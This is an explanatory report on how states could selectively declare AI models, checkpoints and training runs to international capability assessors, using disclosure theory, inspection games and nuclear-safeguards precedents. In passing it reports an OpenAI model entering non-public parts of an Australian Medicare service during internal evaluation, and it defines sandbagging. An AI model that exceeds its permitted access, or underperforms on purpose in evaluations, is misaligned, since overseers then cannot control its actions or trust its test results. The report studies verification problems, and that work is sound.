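# Selective Declaration of AI Models and Training Runs to International Capability Assessors

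## What an AI capability assessor examines and who chooses it

An AI capability assessor is a body that tests whether AI systems can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Today's assessors are national institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research. Researchers have also drafted international agreements under which states would slow or stop AI development once tests showed that AI systems were too capable. Under any such agreement, each party would have to declare, or formally state, which models, training runs, computing clusters or sites fall under the rules. Selective declaration means choosing what to declare or submit so that the assessor sees an unrepresentative part of what exists.

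No state is yet required to declare its AI models to an international body, so no state has been caught making a misleading declaration. The concern that states would do so rests on reasoning about incentives and on analogy with arms control. The evidence on how assessors get access to models is stronger because it comes from AI practice.

### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what current AI can do. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds text and other data through the model on thousands of chips for weeks or months, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text slightly better. A training run is one continuous process of computation that produces or changes a model's weights. Pretraining is one training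 run, and each later round of training is another.

Engineers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during a training run, partly so that they can restart if hardware fails. Early checkpoints are usually much weaker than late ones, and any of them can be the starting point for another model. "The model" could therefore refer to many different files, and a developer who agrees to hand it over can choose among them.

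A freshly pretrained model, called a base model, is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Developers fix this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or with rewards for solving tasks. They can fine-tune the same base model into a chat assistant, a programming agent and a tool for intelligence analysts. Developers also distil models by training a second, often smaller, model on the outputs of the first. A model lineage is a base model and everything derived from it by further training, fine-tuning or distillation. A descendant may be weaker than its ancestor in most fields but much more dangerous in one.

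Release comes late in this process, if at all. Staff typically use a new model inside the organisation first, and a model that stays there is an internal model. Internal models can already cause trouble. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

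### What a test measures and how a result could stop a program

In a capability evaluation, the assessor gives a model tasks that serve as proxies for dangerous activities, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice network, and counts how many it completes. To find the upper limit of what the model can do, the assessor tries different prompts, supplies tools, allows repeated attempts and, if the developer permits it, uses a version trained without refusals.

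How close the assessor gets to that limit depends on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system and includes the ability to fine-tune it. Outside evaluators often get black-box access and only days to work; Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limited access produces false negatives, in which the test misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

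A capability trigger is a measured level of AI ability that, once reached, obliges the parties to halt or restrict development. The parties would agree in advance on a set of tasks and a threshold score, and the assessor would run the tasks on a submitted model. If the model met the threshold, the parties would have to stop training, withhold release, or do whatever else the agreement prescribed. No international agreement in force contains such a trigger, though draft agreements do. A limit on computing power can apply before training starts, but a capability trigger can take effect only after someone has tested the right model, and the party that would have to stop supplies that model.

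### A declaration that is true and misleading

In nuclear safeguards, a declaration is correct if it truthfully describes what it covers, and complete if it covers everything that should have been declared. An assessor can check whether a statement about a model is correct by examining that model, but no amount of work on it will show whether the party failed to declare other models or training runs.

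A hypothetical state has three lineages. Lineage A is a public assistant. Lineage B is a stronger successor from a new pretraining run, and only the developer's staff use it. Lineage C is the defence ministry's fine-tuned version of B. C is strictly a branch of B's lineage, but it has its own letter because a different institution holds it and different rules may apply to it. An agreement sets a trigger at 50% on a suite of 100 hacking tasks. The scores below are what a competent assessor would find if it tested all three.

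| Lineage | What it is | Score | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public assistant | 30% | Yes |
| B | Internal successor | 62% | No |
| C | Defence ministry's derivative of B | 71% | No |

The state declares A and gives the assessor everything it asks for. The assessor correctly concludes that A solves about 30% of the tasks, well below the trigger. With 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%. With 400 tasks, the interval narrows to between 25.5% and 34.5%. Testing A on more tasks makes its estimated score more precise but does not change the 32-point gap between A and B.

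The assessor misses most of what the agreement was meant to detect. The state already has two systems above the trigger, and its developer may be using B to build B's successor. The other parties, reading an honest report on A, will also misjudge the pace of progress, since A belongs to an older generation. A reader in a foreign ministry could easily mistake the true finding that Model A is below the trigger for a finding that the state is.

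Whether the state has broken a rule depends on the agreement's text. If the agreement covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and all three qualify, the declaration is correct but incomplete. If it covers only released models, the same declaration is correct and complete, because the state had no duty to mention B or C. If it covers internal models but exempts military ones, the state broke the rules by omitting B but not by omitting C. A clause that places a class of systems outside the rules is a scope exclusion, and it can leave an assessor as uninformed as a lie would.

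Checking whether a declaration is correct can sometimes raise the question of whether it is complete. Suppose the developer trained the latest version of A on outputs from B. By the definition above, that version also belongs to B's lineage, and a truthful account of A's training data would reveal that B exists. This is one reason an assessor might want records as well as the model. Charnock and colleagues include training data in the information an evaluator could receive, and observe that the information evaluators do receive is limited and often impossible to verify.

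### The forms of selective declaration

The simplest form of selective declaration is to omit a lineage, as the invented state does with B. The state doesn't have to tamper with the test or say anything false about A, but it must keep B's computing clusters, staff and running costs out of view or explain them some other way.

A state that cannot hide B might declare it but choose which checkpoint the assessor tests. Suppose a copy of B saved before the last round of fine-tuning scores 41%. Declaring that copy as the current version would be incorrect, but the state could accurately call it "a checkpoint of B" and the assessor would still record a score below the trigger. In principle, a rule specifying which checkpoint a party must submit would fix this, but someone would then have to confirm that the submitted file is that checkpoint.

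The state could also move B into an exempt category, for example by transferring the program to its defence ministry. The transfer would change the contract and perhaps the building, but not the weights. This route is attractive because it may involve no breach. It is also hard for outsiders to judge, since defence ministries do have legitimate programs and legitimate reasons to keep them secret.

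A state can gain by declaring a model either before or after its abilities improve, depending on the rules. If declarations fall due every January and July, the state can declare B in January, when it scores 41%, fine-tune it to 62% in February, and not have to declare it again until July. The January declaration was accurate when made, but it is out of date for five months. If an agreement let each party keep whatever it held on the day it declared, a state would gain by declaring after a jump in ability, because the higher level would become its permitted baseline.

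### Problems that resemble it

An honest omission leaves the same gap in the file as a deliberate one. A large developer produces many experimental branches and abandoned runs, and the official who fills in the form may never hear of some of them. The assessor cannot infer intent from a single missing entry, but a pattern of omissions is better evidence. Models omitted by accident should be varied and mostly minor, so a state that repeatedly leaves out its strongest system should have to explain why. It should also have to explain any resistance to correcting an entry once someone has asked.

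Disputes over thresholds differ from selective declaration because both sides know about the model. B might score 48% on one suite and 53% on another, or the rule might count computation in a way that leaves out some of B's later training. The parties can argue openly about either issue. The two problems overlap when a state uses a strained reading of the threshold as an excuse for not declaring a model.

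The mistake most likely to do harm is confusing selective declaration with a model's underperformance in a test. A low score can come from too little time, from safeguards that block the answers, or from sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during evaluation. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator restricted to the commercial product faces guardrails that hide the model's full ability, and usage limits that may keep the sample too small. Deeper access helps with all of these problems. It might show that A's true score is 38% rather than 30%, but it would reveal nothing about B unless A's records pointed to B. Spending on better testing therefore can't replace a way of finding out what else the state has.

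### What exists in December 2026

No international body has compulsory power to inspect frontier AI. Assessors negotiate their access, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies often submit to outside assessment when no law requires it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means. METR has had access to some internal models by agreement with the companies.

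The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that self-reporting by developers cannot replace external oversight. It describes a scheme, still under discussion, in which a developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm this before granting access. Leaving out a training run would then require the cooperation of the chip company, which has its own records. This protection is weaker where the developer owns its chips or the state controls both companies.

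The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade consultations in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the governments agreed to establish a continuing dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and did not specify which incidents the channel would cover.

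Judging by the public statements, neither arrangement obliges anyone to list models. A warning channel reports an event after it has happened, and the state sending the warning decides whether there is anything to report. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the November talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), a Chinese commentary drawing on people close to the negotiations, expected the talks to cover how to grade risks, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and the consequences of not reporting them. It also said the two governments had not yet agreed on what counts as a major risk.

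It is unclear whether the round met. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying on 10 November that there had been conversations "at a technical level", which may have meant preparations, and that there was nothing to announce. EconoTimes reported a week later that the governments had still not published a date. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the session as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the session took place, and as of 5 December there is no public record of a decision from it.

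Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention the dialogue round. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and nothing in Bessent's description would let an outsider learn that a system like lineage C exists. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December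 at the G20 summit in Miami.

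## Formal models of disclosure and inspection

Predictions of how states would behave if required to declare their AI models have to come from theory. Economists have studied how sellers choose what to reveal about their goods and how managers choose what to tell investors. Nuclear safeguards specialists have calculated how many items an inspector must check to catch a state that cheats, and political scientists have asked why states so seldom let inspectors in. Almost none of this work was about AI, so its results apply only by analogy, and in several places the analogy is poor.

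### Why silence can amount to a confession

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently found that a party holding verifiable evidence may be unable to profit from withholding it, a result known as unravelling. Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 13*, illustrate it with a seller whose product has one of a finite number of quality levels. The seller can prove that the quality is at least a certain level, or stay silent, but cannot make a false claim. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. The argument has to be reversed for AI, because a state subject to a capability trigger wants its models to look weak, whereas a seller wants the product to look good.

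Suppose a state wants to look weak, and its best model solves 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a set of hacking tasks, with each score equally likely. Submitting the model proves the score and has no other effect on the state. If no state submitted, the assessor's best guess about a silent state would be the average, 50%. A state at 10% or 30% would look weaker by submitting, so it submits. That leaves states at 50%, 70% and 90% silent, and the assessor's guess rises to 70%. Now the state at 50% does better by submitting, which raises the guess to 80%, so the state at 70% submits too. Only the state at 90% stays silent, and the assessor correctly infers its score.

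In this model, each state discloses its evidence voluntarily because the assessor would otherwise group that state with stronger ones. The argument holds only if the evidence is verifiable and free to disclose, everyone knows that the state has it, and the assessor can act on silence.

The first of these conditions is harder to meet for AI models. A high score comes close to proving that a model can do the tasks, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it cannot, since a test can miss abilities. Tests therefore give good support to the claim Georgiadis's seller needs to prove, "at least this good", but poor support to the claim a state under a capability trigger needs to prove, "at most this good".

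Acting on silence is also harder for an assessor than for a buyer. A buyer who hears nothing can offer less. An assessor working under a treaty may need a test result above the threshold before anyone has to stop training. A state then loses nothing by staying silent, whatever the assessor privately concludes. The drafters could fix this by writing a consequence into the agreement, such as having the parties treat any model withheld from testing as above the threshold. That clause would apply in practice only to models the other parties know about.

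### When the assessor does not know whether a model exists

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, covers two standard explanations for why real firms withhold information: disclosure may be costly, or outsiders may not know whether the firm has anything to disclose. The second is closer to the problem of selective declaration, and the model of it goes back to Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Dye studied why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. In the model, investors cannot be sure that the manager has a forecast, so a manager with an unfavorable one can stay silent and be mistaken for a manager who has none.

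As an example for AI, let x be the capability of a state's program, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability q the state has a finished model, and submitting it would reveal x. Otherwise it has nothing to submit. The state wants the assessor's estimate of x to be as low as possible, so it submits a model when x is below some threshold t and otherwise claims to have nothing ready.

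The silent states are then a mixture. A share 1 − q of all states have no finished model, and their average capability is 1/2. A share q(1 − t) are hiding a model stronger than t, and the average capability of these states is (1 + t)/2. The assessor's estimate for a silent state is the weighted average:

[(1 − q) × 1/2 + q(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)] = (1 − qt²) ÷ [2(1 − qt)]

A state whose capability is exactly t must gain nothing by switching between submission and silence, or the threshold would lie somewhere else. The estimate for silence must therefore equal t. Setting the two equal gives 1 − qt² = 2t − 2qt², which rearranges to qt² − 2t + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

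t = (1 − √(1 − q)) ÷ q

| Chance that a state has a finished model (q) | Threshold, and estimate for a silent state (t) | Average capability of the hidden models | Chance that a silent state is hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 90% |

At q = 0.5, a state hides its model whenever the capability is above t = 0.59. The assessor reasons perfectly but still underestimates the hidden models by about 0.2 on average, because it cannot distinguish the states hiding a model from those that honestly have none. As q approaches 1, states without a model become rare, t approaches 1 and unravelling returns.

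An assessor gains a great deal from knowing how many models exist, even before testing any of them. If chip or electricity records establish that a state completed a large training run in March, the state can no longer pretend it has nothing to submit. Even a chance of learning whether a model exists helps the assessor. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm discloses more when investors are more likely to find out whether it has received information. In the worked case with q = 0.5, giving the assessor an even chance of learning whether a finished model exists raises the threshold from 0.59 to about 0.72.

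The worked case makes the assessor look more effective by assuming that a state with no finished model has average capability. This assumption comes from Dye's model, in which a firm has some underlying value whether or not its manager has a forecast. If the assessor instead treats such a state as having no capability, silence looks less suspicious and strong states hide more. The same steps then give t = (1 − √(1 − q²)) ÷ q, which is about 0.27 at q = 0.5 and 0.63 at q = 0.9.

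A bigger difference is that a leading AI power would never be silent, because it would always have a model to submit, such as the public assistant, lineage A, in the first section's invented example. The assessor would see a cooperative state that had declared one model and would wonder whether it had a second. Dye's reasoning still applies to the second model, with q now the chance that an unannounced successor exists. But in Dye's setting everyone agrees on q, whereas here the state can lower the assessor's estimate of it by hiding computing clusters and staff.

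### Choosing which checkpoint to submit

A state that declares a lineage can still choose which checkpoint the assessor tests, much as a developer can test several variants privately before entering one on a public leaderboard. Suppose the state has ten checkpoints whose scores follow a normal distribution. On average, the lowest score will be 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the mean is 55% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the state can expect its weakest checkpoint to score about 47% and its strongest about 63%. With the trigger at 50%, it can expect to pass by submitting the weakest.

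An assessor who knows that the state picked the lowest-scoring of ten checkpoints can correct for it by adding 7.7 points to the score. The corrected score estimates the mean better than the score of a randomly chosen checkpoint. The lowest of ten normal scores has a standard deviation 0.59 times that of a single score, here 2.9 points instead of 5, because normal distributions thin out so fast at the ends that the extremes cluster.

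Fishman and Hagerty (1990) modeled a sender who discloses a single observation to a receiver with limited attention. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked whether a decision maker learns more from the best results in a larger set or from the same number of results picked at random. The answer depends on the distribution's reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a value divided by the probability of falling below that value. For some distributions, selection always helps a receiver who accounts for it, and for others it always hurts.

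In the 2018 working version, Di Tillio and colleagues explain the comparison with a simple accept-or-reject decision. They hold the rate of wrong acceptances fixed and ask whether selection raises or lowers the rate of wrong rejections. Selection lowers it when the variation is normally distributed, but selection of the highest values raises it when the variation is exponential, meaning that the lowest values are the most common and higher values are increasingly rare. With the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, selection makes no difference as long as the receiver knows how many results the sender chose from.

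For a state picking its lowest score, the harmful case is the mirror image, in which most copies score just below a ceiling and a long tail scores much lower. Checkpoints from a single training run could well look like that, since late checkpoints are close to the model's full ability and early ones are far below it. The lowest of ten scores then varies about 1.24 times as much as the score of a random copy, so the assessor loses precision even after a perfect correction.

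To correct the score perfectly, the assessor also needs to know how many checkpoints the state chose from. If the state chose between 2, the assessor should add 0.56 standard deviations to the score; if it chose among 100, the assessor should add 2.51. In the example, a submitted score of 47% would then imply a mean anywhere from 50% to 60%. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the size of the larger set tends to hurt the evaluator, though selected evidence can sometimes still be better for the evaluator than random evidence. As in Dye's model, a reliable count would solve much of the assessor's problem.

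The researcher in the model draws independent results from a fixed distribution and must spend resources on each draw. An AI developer saves checkpoints anyway, with little extra effort, and successive checkpoints are closely related. The developer can also make a weak copy by further training, so the set it chooses from has no fixed size. The evaluator in the model wants to know the underlying average, while a capability trigger depends on the strongest AI model a state has. In the example with normally distributed scores, the submitted copy scores about 15 points below the strongest one, and an assessor who perfectly corrects the estimate to the average closes only half of that gap.

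### Checking a list of sites

An agreement might also require each state to declare its large data centres and what each one does, and inspectors could then visit some of them. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s, when, according to *Inspection games in arms control*, the main concern was a nuclear test ban. They model it as a game between an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may gain by breaking the rules and will hide the violation as well as it can. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which also covers auditing and environmental surveillance.

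Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a version for arms control. A state that complies gets 0. A state that cheats gains d if it escapes detection and loses b if the inspector catches it. Let β be the probability that cheating escapes detection. Cheating then has an expected value of dβ − b(1 − β), and the state is better off complying when this is negative, that is, when

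β < b ÷ (b + d)

To deter violations, the inspector must catch more than half of them if the gain equals the penalty, and more than 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty.

How often will inspectors catch a violation? Suppose a state lists N sites, k of the descriptions are false, and inspectors visit n sites at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n sites out of N, and C(N − k, n) of those choices miss every false one. The chance of visiting at least one false site is therefore

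1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

If 2 of 100 listed sites are false, 20 inspections find at least one of them 36% of the time. The first false site is among the 80 unvisited ones with probability 80/100, and if so the second is too with probability 79/99, so inspectors miss both 64% of the time. Fifty inspections find at least one 75% of the time. Under Avenhaus's condition, 20 inspections deter a state only if its gain from cheating is below about 0.57 times the penalty, while 50 deter it even if the gain is three times the penalty.

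Nuclear inspectors use this formula in practice. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) applies it to used reactor fuel, from which a state could take plutonium for a weapon. In one example, a pond holds 2,500 fuel assemblies with about 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and the state wants 8 kilograms. It could empty four assemblies or remove a single fuel pin from each of 384. A quick viewing device detects only emptied assemblies, a slower camera detects when 30% of the pins are gone, and a much slower scanner can detect one missing pin. To have a 90% chance of detecting the theft whichever way the state removes the plutonium, inspectors would check 172 assemblies with the viewer, 543 with the camera and 379 with the scanner, which would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours of measurement.

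Krieger and colleagues assume that each instrument gives a clear yes or no, so detection depends only on whether the inspector selects the right item. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes the fuller calculation that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, uses. It also includes the chance that an inspector recognises a defect in a selected item. In the example above, if inspectors recognise a false site only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 36% to 19% with 20 inspections, and from 75% to 44% with 50. The chance of recognising a defect could be low for AI, because an inspector standing in a data centre cannot see what the chips are computing.

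Bevill and colleagues define detection probability over the "declared population", which excludes any site missing from the list. Inspectors who visited all 100 listed sites would be certain to find the two false ones, but they would have no chance of finding an unlisted 101st unless a listed site held some clue to it.

A state that means to cheat will notice this. Suppose satellites, informants and other sources would expose an unlisted site 10% of the time. The state would leave the site off the list, because a false description would be caught 36% of the time. Increasing the number of inspections from 20 to 50 then deters nothing, since the state was not going to falsify the description of a listed site anyway. To deter the omission, the penalty would have to be more than nine times the gain. More inspections of declared sites are worth paying for only until omission becomes the easier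 way to cheat. After that, the money is better spent on finding unlisted sites.

In Avenhaus's model, false alarms harm both sides, and steady compliance cannot last if the inspector decides each time whether to inspect. An inspector who expects the state to comply would rather skip the inspection than risk a false alarm, and a state that expects no inspection will cheat. The inspector can avoid this problem by publicly committing in advance to inspect and to accept a stated rate of false alarms. Today's AI assessors cannot make that commitment because they have to negotiate their access.

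The sampling formula suits data centres, which are large and stay in place, better than it suits models. A model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, delete before a visit or turn into a new version with a modest amount of training, so there is no stable N to sample from. The deterrence condition is also hard to apply, because nobody knows the payoffs. If a government believed that a lead in AI would be decisive, its d would be so large that only near-certain detection could deter it.

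### Why an innocent state might refuse inspection

In the unravelling argument, a state with nothing to hide loses nothing by disclosing, so only a state with something to hide stays silent. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why even a state with nothing to hide often loses a lot by disclosing to a rival. Inspectors who confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons also learn how to attack the base.

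Their model has a monitoring state and a state that might arm. In each period the monitoring state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly action, such as war or building up its own arms. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in arms. Investment costs c and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the state is open. A state that is caught loses the rewards of the deal. Covert cheating does not pay when

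δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

Here S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict, G is what the cheating state would gain by becoming armed, compared with what it would get under punishment, and δ discounts the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the state can lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because monitoring exposes the attempt or because the attempt succeeds and is exposed by its success.

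An example with invented numbers (S = 4, G = 20 and c = 0.2, with no discounting) shows how speed matters. The monitor must be able to detect at least 16% of failed attempts if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and at least 39% if the chance is 10%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum level of openness, set by the security requirement. Opening up improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, and beyond that level the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If the requirement limits τ to 30%, the deal in the example works at the slower rate of arming but is impossible at the faster one, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing of military value, however tempting it is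 to cheat.

A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating when compliant states also refuse, to protect other secrets. Suppose 30% of states are cheating and 90% of cheats refuse inspection. If only 5% of compliant states refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 30% to 89%. If 60% of compliant states refuse, the probability rises only to 39%.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which obstructed inspections before the 2003 war although it no longer had banned weapons. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it could have exposed him to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. Their other cases fit the theory too. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared inspectors would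 discover how low its stocks had fallen. These are historical interpretations rather than controlled tests, and governments had other reasons for refusing inspections, but the internal documents they cite show officials weighing the benefits of arms control against the security risks of inspection.

The tradeoff between transparency and security probably applies more strongly to AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) extends it to declared American and Chinese training runs. An inspector who sees how a model was trained may learn methods that help a rival build its own, and a stolen copy of the weights would give the rival the capability itself. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements without inspections to be harder for cyber weapons than for warships, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian. AI models are more like cyber weapons in this respect.

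In Coe and Vaynman's model, when a state succeeds in arming secretly, everyone learns of it at once, because the state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. This assumption fits AI less well. A state with a secret frontier model might prefer to say nothing and use the model to build a better one. Its success would then not reveal the cheating, and detection would depend more on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman also assume that only one side can arm, but this matters less, because they show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can.

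Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while revealing less. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles became possible after the United States dropped its demand for "anytime anywhere" inspections and devised a sensor for one missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying could in principle remove the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust it, and Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection team in Iraq.

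The other way to reach a deal is to leave the most sensitive places out of it. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this by providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspections might have given the United States targets for a future attack. They argue that insisting on stricter terms might have prevented any deal. Under a nuclear exemption of this kind, inspectors can still watch the large, slow plants that make the material for a bomb. An AI agreement that exempted military sites would offer less reassurance, because a defence ministry can receive a finished model as a file.

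## What treaties and laws leave outside: military, classified and unreleased systems

Treaties and laws often exempt military, classified or unreleased systems, so a state can lawfully keep an AI program away from an assessor. States have decades of experience with such exemptions in nuclear agreements, but these are relevant to AI only by analogy. AI laws are direct evidence of what governments have chosen to exempt.

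### Nuclear-weapon states list their own sites

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States keep nuclear weapons. Every other member must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, explains in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that inspectors must verify that these countries' declarations are both correct and complete.

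The five nuclear-weapon states have made "voluntary offers" instead. Each tells the IAEA which facilities it is offering, and the agency applies safeguards at the ones it selects.

Article 1(b) of the American agreement with the IAEA requires the United States to supply a list of facilities "not associated with activities with direct national security significance". The United States decides which facilities those are, and may add or remove entries "as it deems appropriate". Under Article 2(b), the agency picks from "the then current list", so it has no right to inspect a site the United States has left off. Article 34 requires the United States to give notice before it removes a site the agency has selected, except in "exceptional circumstances". The United States can also move material out of a selected facility after notifying the agency, and safeguards on that material then end.

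The inspectors therefore verify only that nobody has withdrawn material from safeguards "except as provided for in this Agreement", and the agreement allows withdrawal. The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 about the five states likewise covers only nuclear material "in selected facilities to which safeguards had been applied".

In four decades, the IAEA inspected about 5% of the licensed nuclear plants that the United States had listed. By December 2020 the list included more than 250 plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The IAEA was collecting accounting data from four of them and had inspected twelve since 1980. Elsewhere the NRC counts thirteen inspected facilities: six power reactors, five fuel factories and two projects for diluting highly enriched uranium.

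According to its preamble, the agreement is meant to show other countries that safeguards would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the agency should spend no more than that purpose requires. Britain made its offer for the same reason, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by ONR, the British nuclear regulator. These agreements were not designed to find secret weapons work, which the five states are allowed to do anyway. An AI agreement with a capability trigger, by contrast, would be meant to restrain the leading powers themselves. If it copied the voluntary-offer design, the invented state from the first section could comply in full by listing only lineage A, the public assistant.

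### Fuel for submarines

States without nuclear weapons have an exemption too. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive agreements, allows a state to use nuclear material for a "non-proscribed military activity", meaning a military use that the NPT does not forbid. In practice, that means fuel for submarine reactors.

The state must tell the agency about the activity and confirm that the material will not go into weapons or break an earlier promise of peaceful use. The state and the agency then agree to suspend safeguards "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Until then, the state must keep the agency informed of the "total quantity and composition" of the unsafeguarded material. The agency must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge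 of the military activity".

The inspectors know how much material they cannot inspect, and roughly for how long or under what circumstances, but not what the navy is doing with it. They learn much less about an American site that was never on the list.

Australia and South Korea are among the governments now discussing such arrangements with the agency. Australia is acquiring nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under the AUKUS pact. *Agenda item 11* (2026), a June 2026 statement from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported that talks with the agency were continuing. The three partners said that the agency would still be able to confirm that Australia had diverted no declared material and had no undeclared nuclear activities. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported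 that South Korea formally notified the agency in September that it wanted to start consultations. South Korea hopes to launch its first boat in the mid-2030s.

The two cases have shown that the text does not settle who on the agency's side must agree. At the Board of Governors on 18 November, China's ambassador said that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor the South Korean fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The agency's director general is to send Australia's finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could refuse it. The AUKUS partners support sending it to the board. In March the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission said it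 was wrong to suggest that anyone would bypass the board, and pointed out that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval reactors.

China has strategic reasons to dislike both submarine programs, so its legal argument is not impartial. But any AI agreement with a military exemption would still raise the question of who should settle the exemption's terms. An inspectorate's staff could do so quietly with the state concerned. A political body would give that state's rivals a say and would probably take much longer.

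### India's line through its own reactors

India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. In 2005 the United States offered it civilian nuclear cooperation, and India promised in return to open more of its nuclear complex to inspection. To do that, it had to say which parts were civilian.

Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told India's Parliament in March 2006 that the country would offer 14 of its 22 existing and planned thermal power reactors for safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already open to inspectors, according to Rediff's *N-separation plan tabled in Parliament* (2006), so the plan added eight. It left out the other eight of the 22, which were two 540-megawatt reactors at Tarapur and six 220-megawatt reactors at Kaiga and Kalpakkam.

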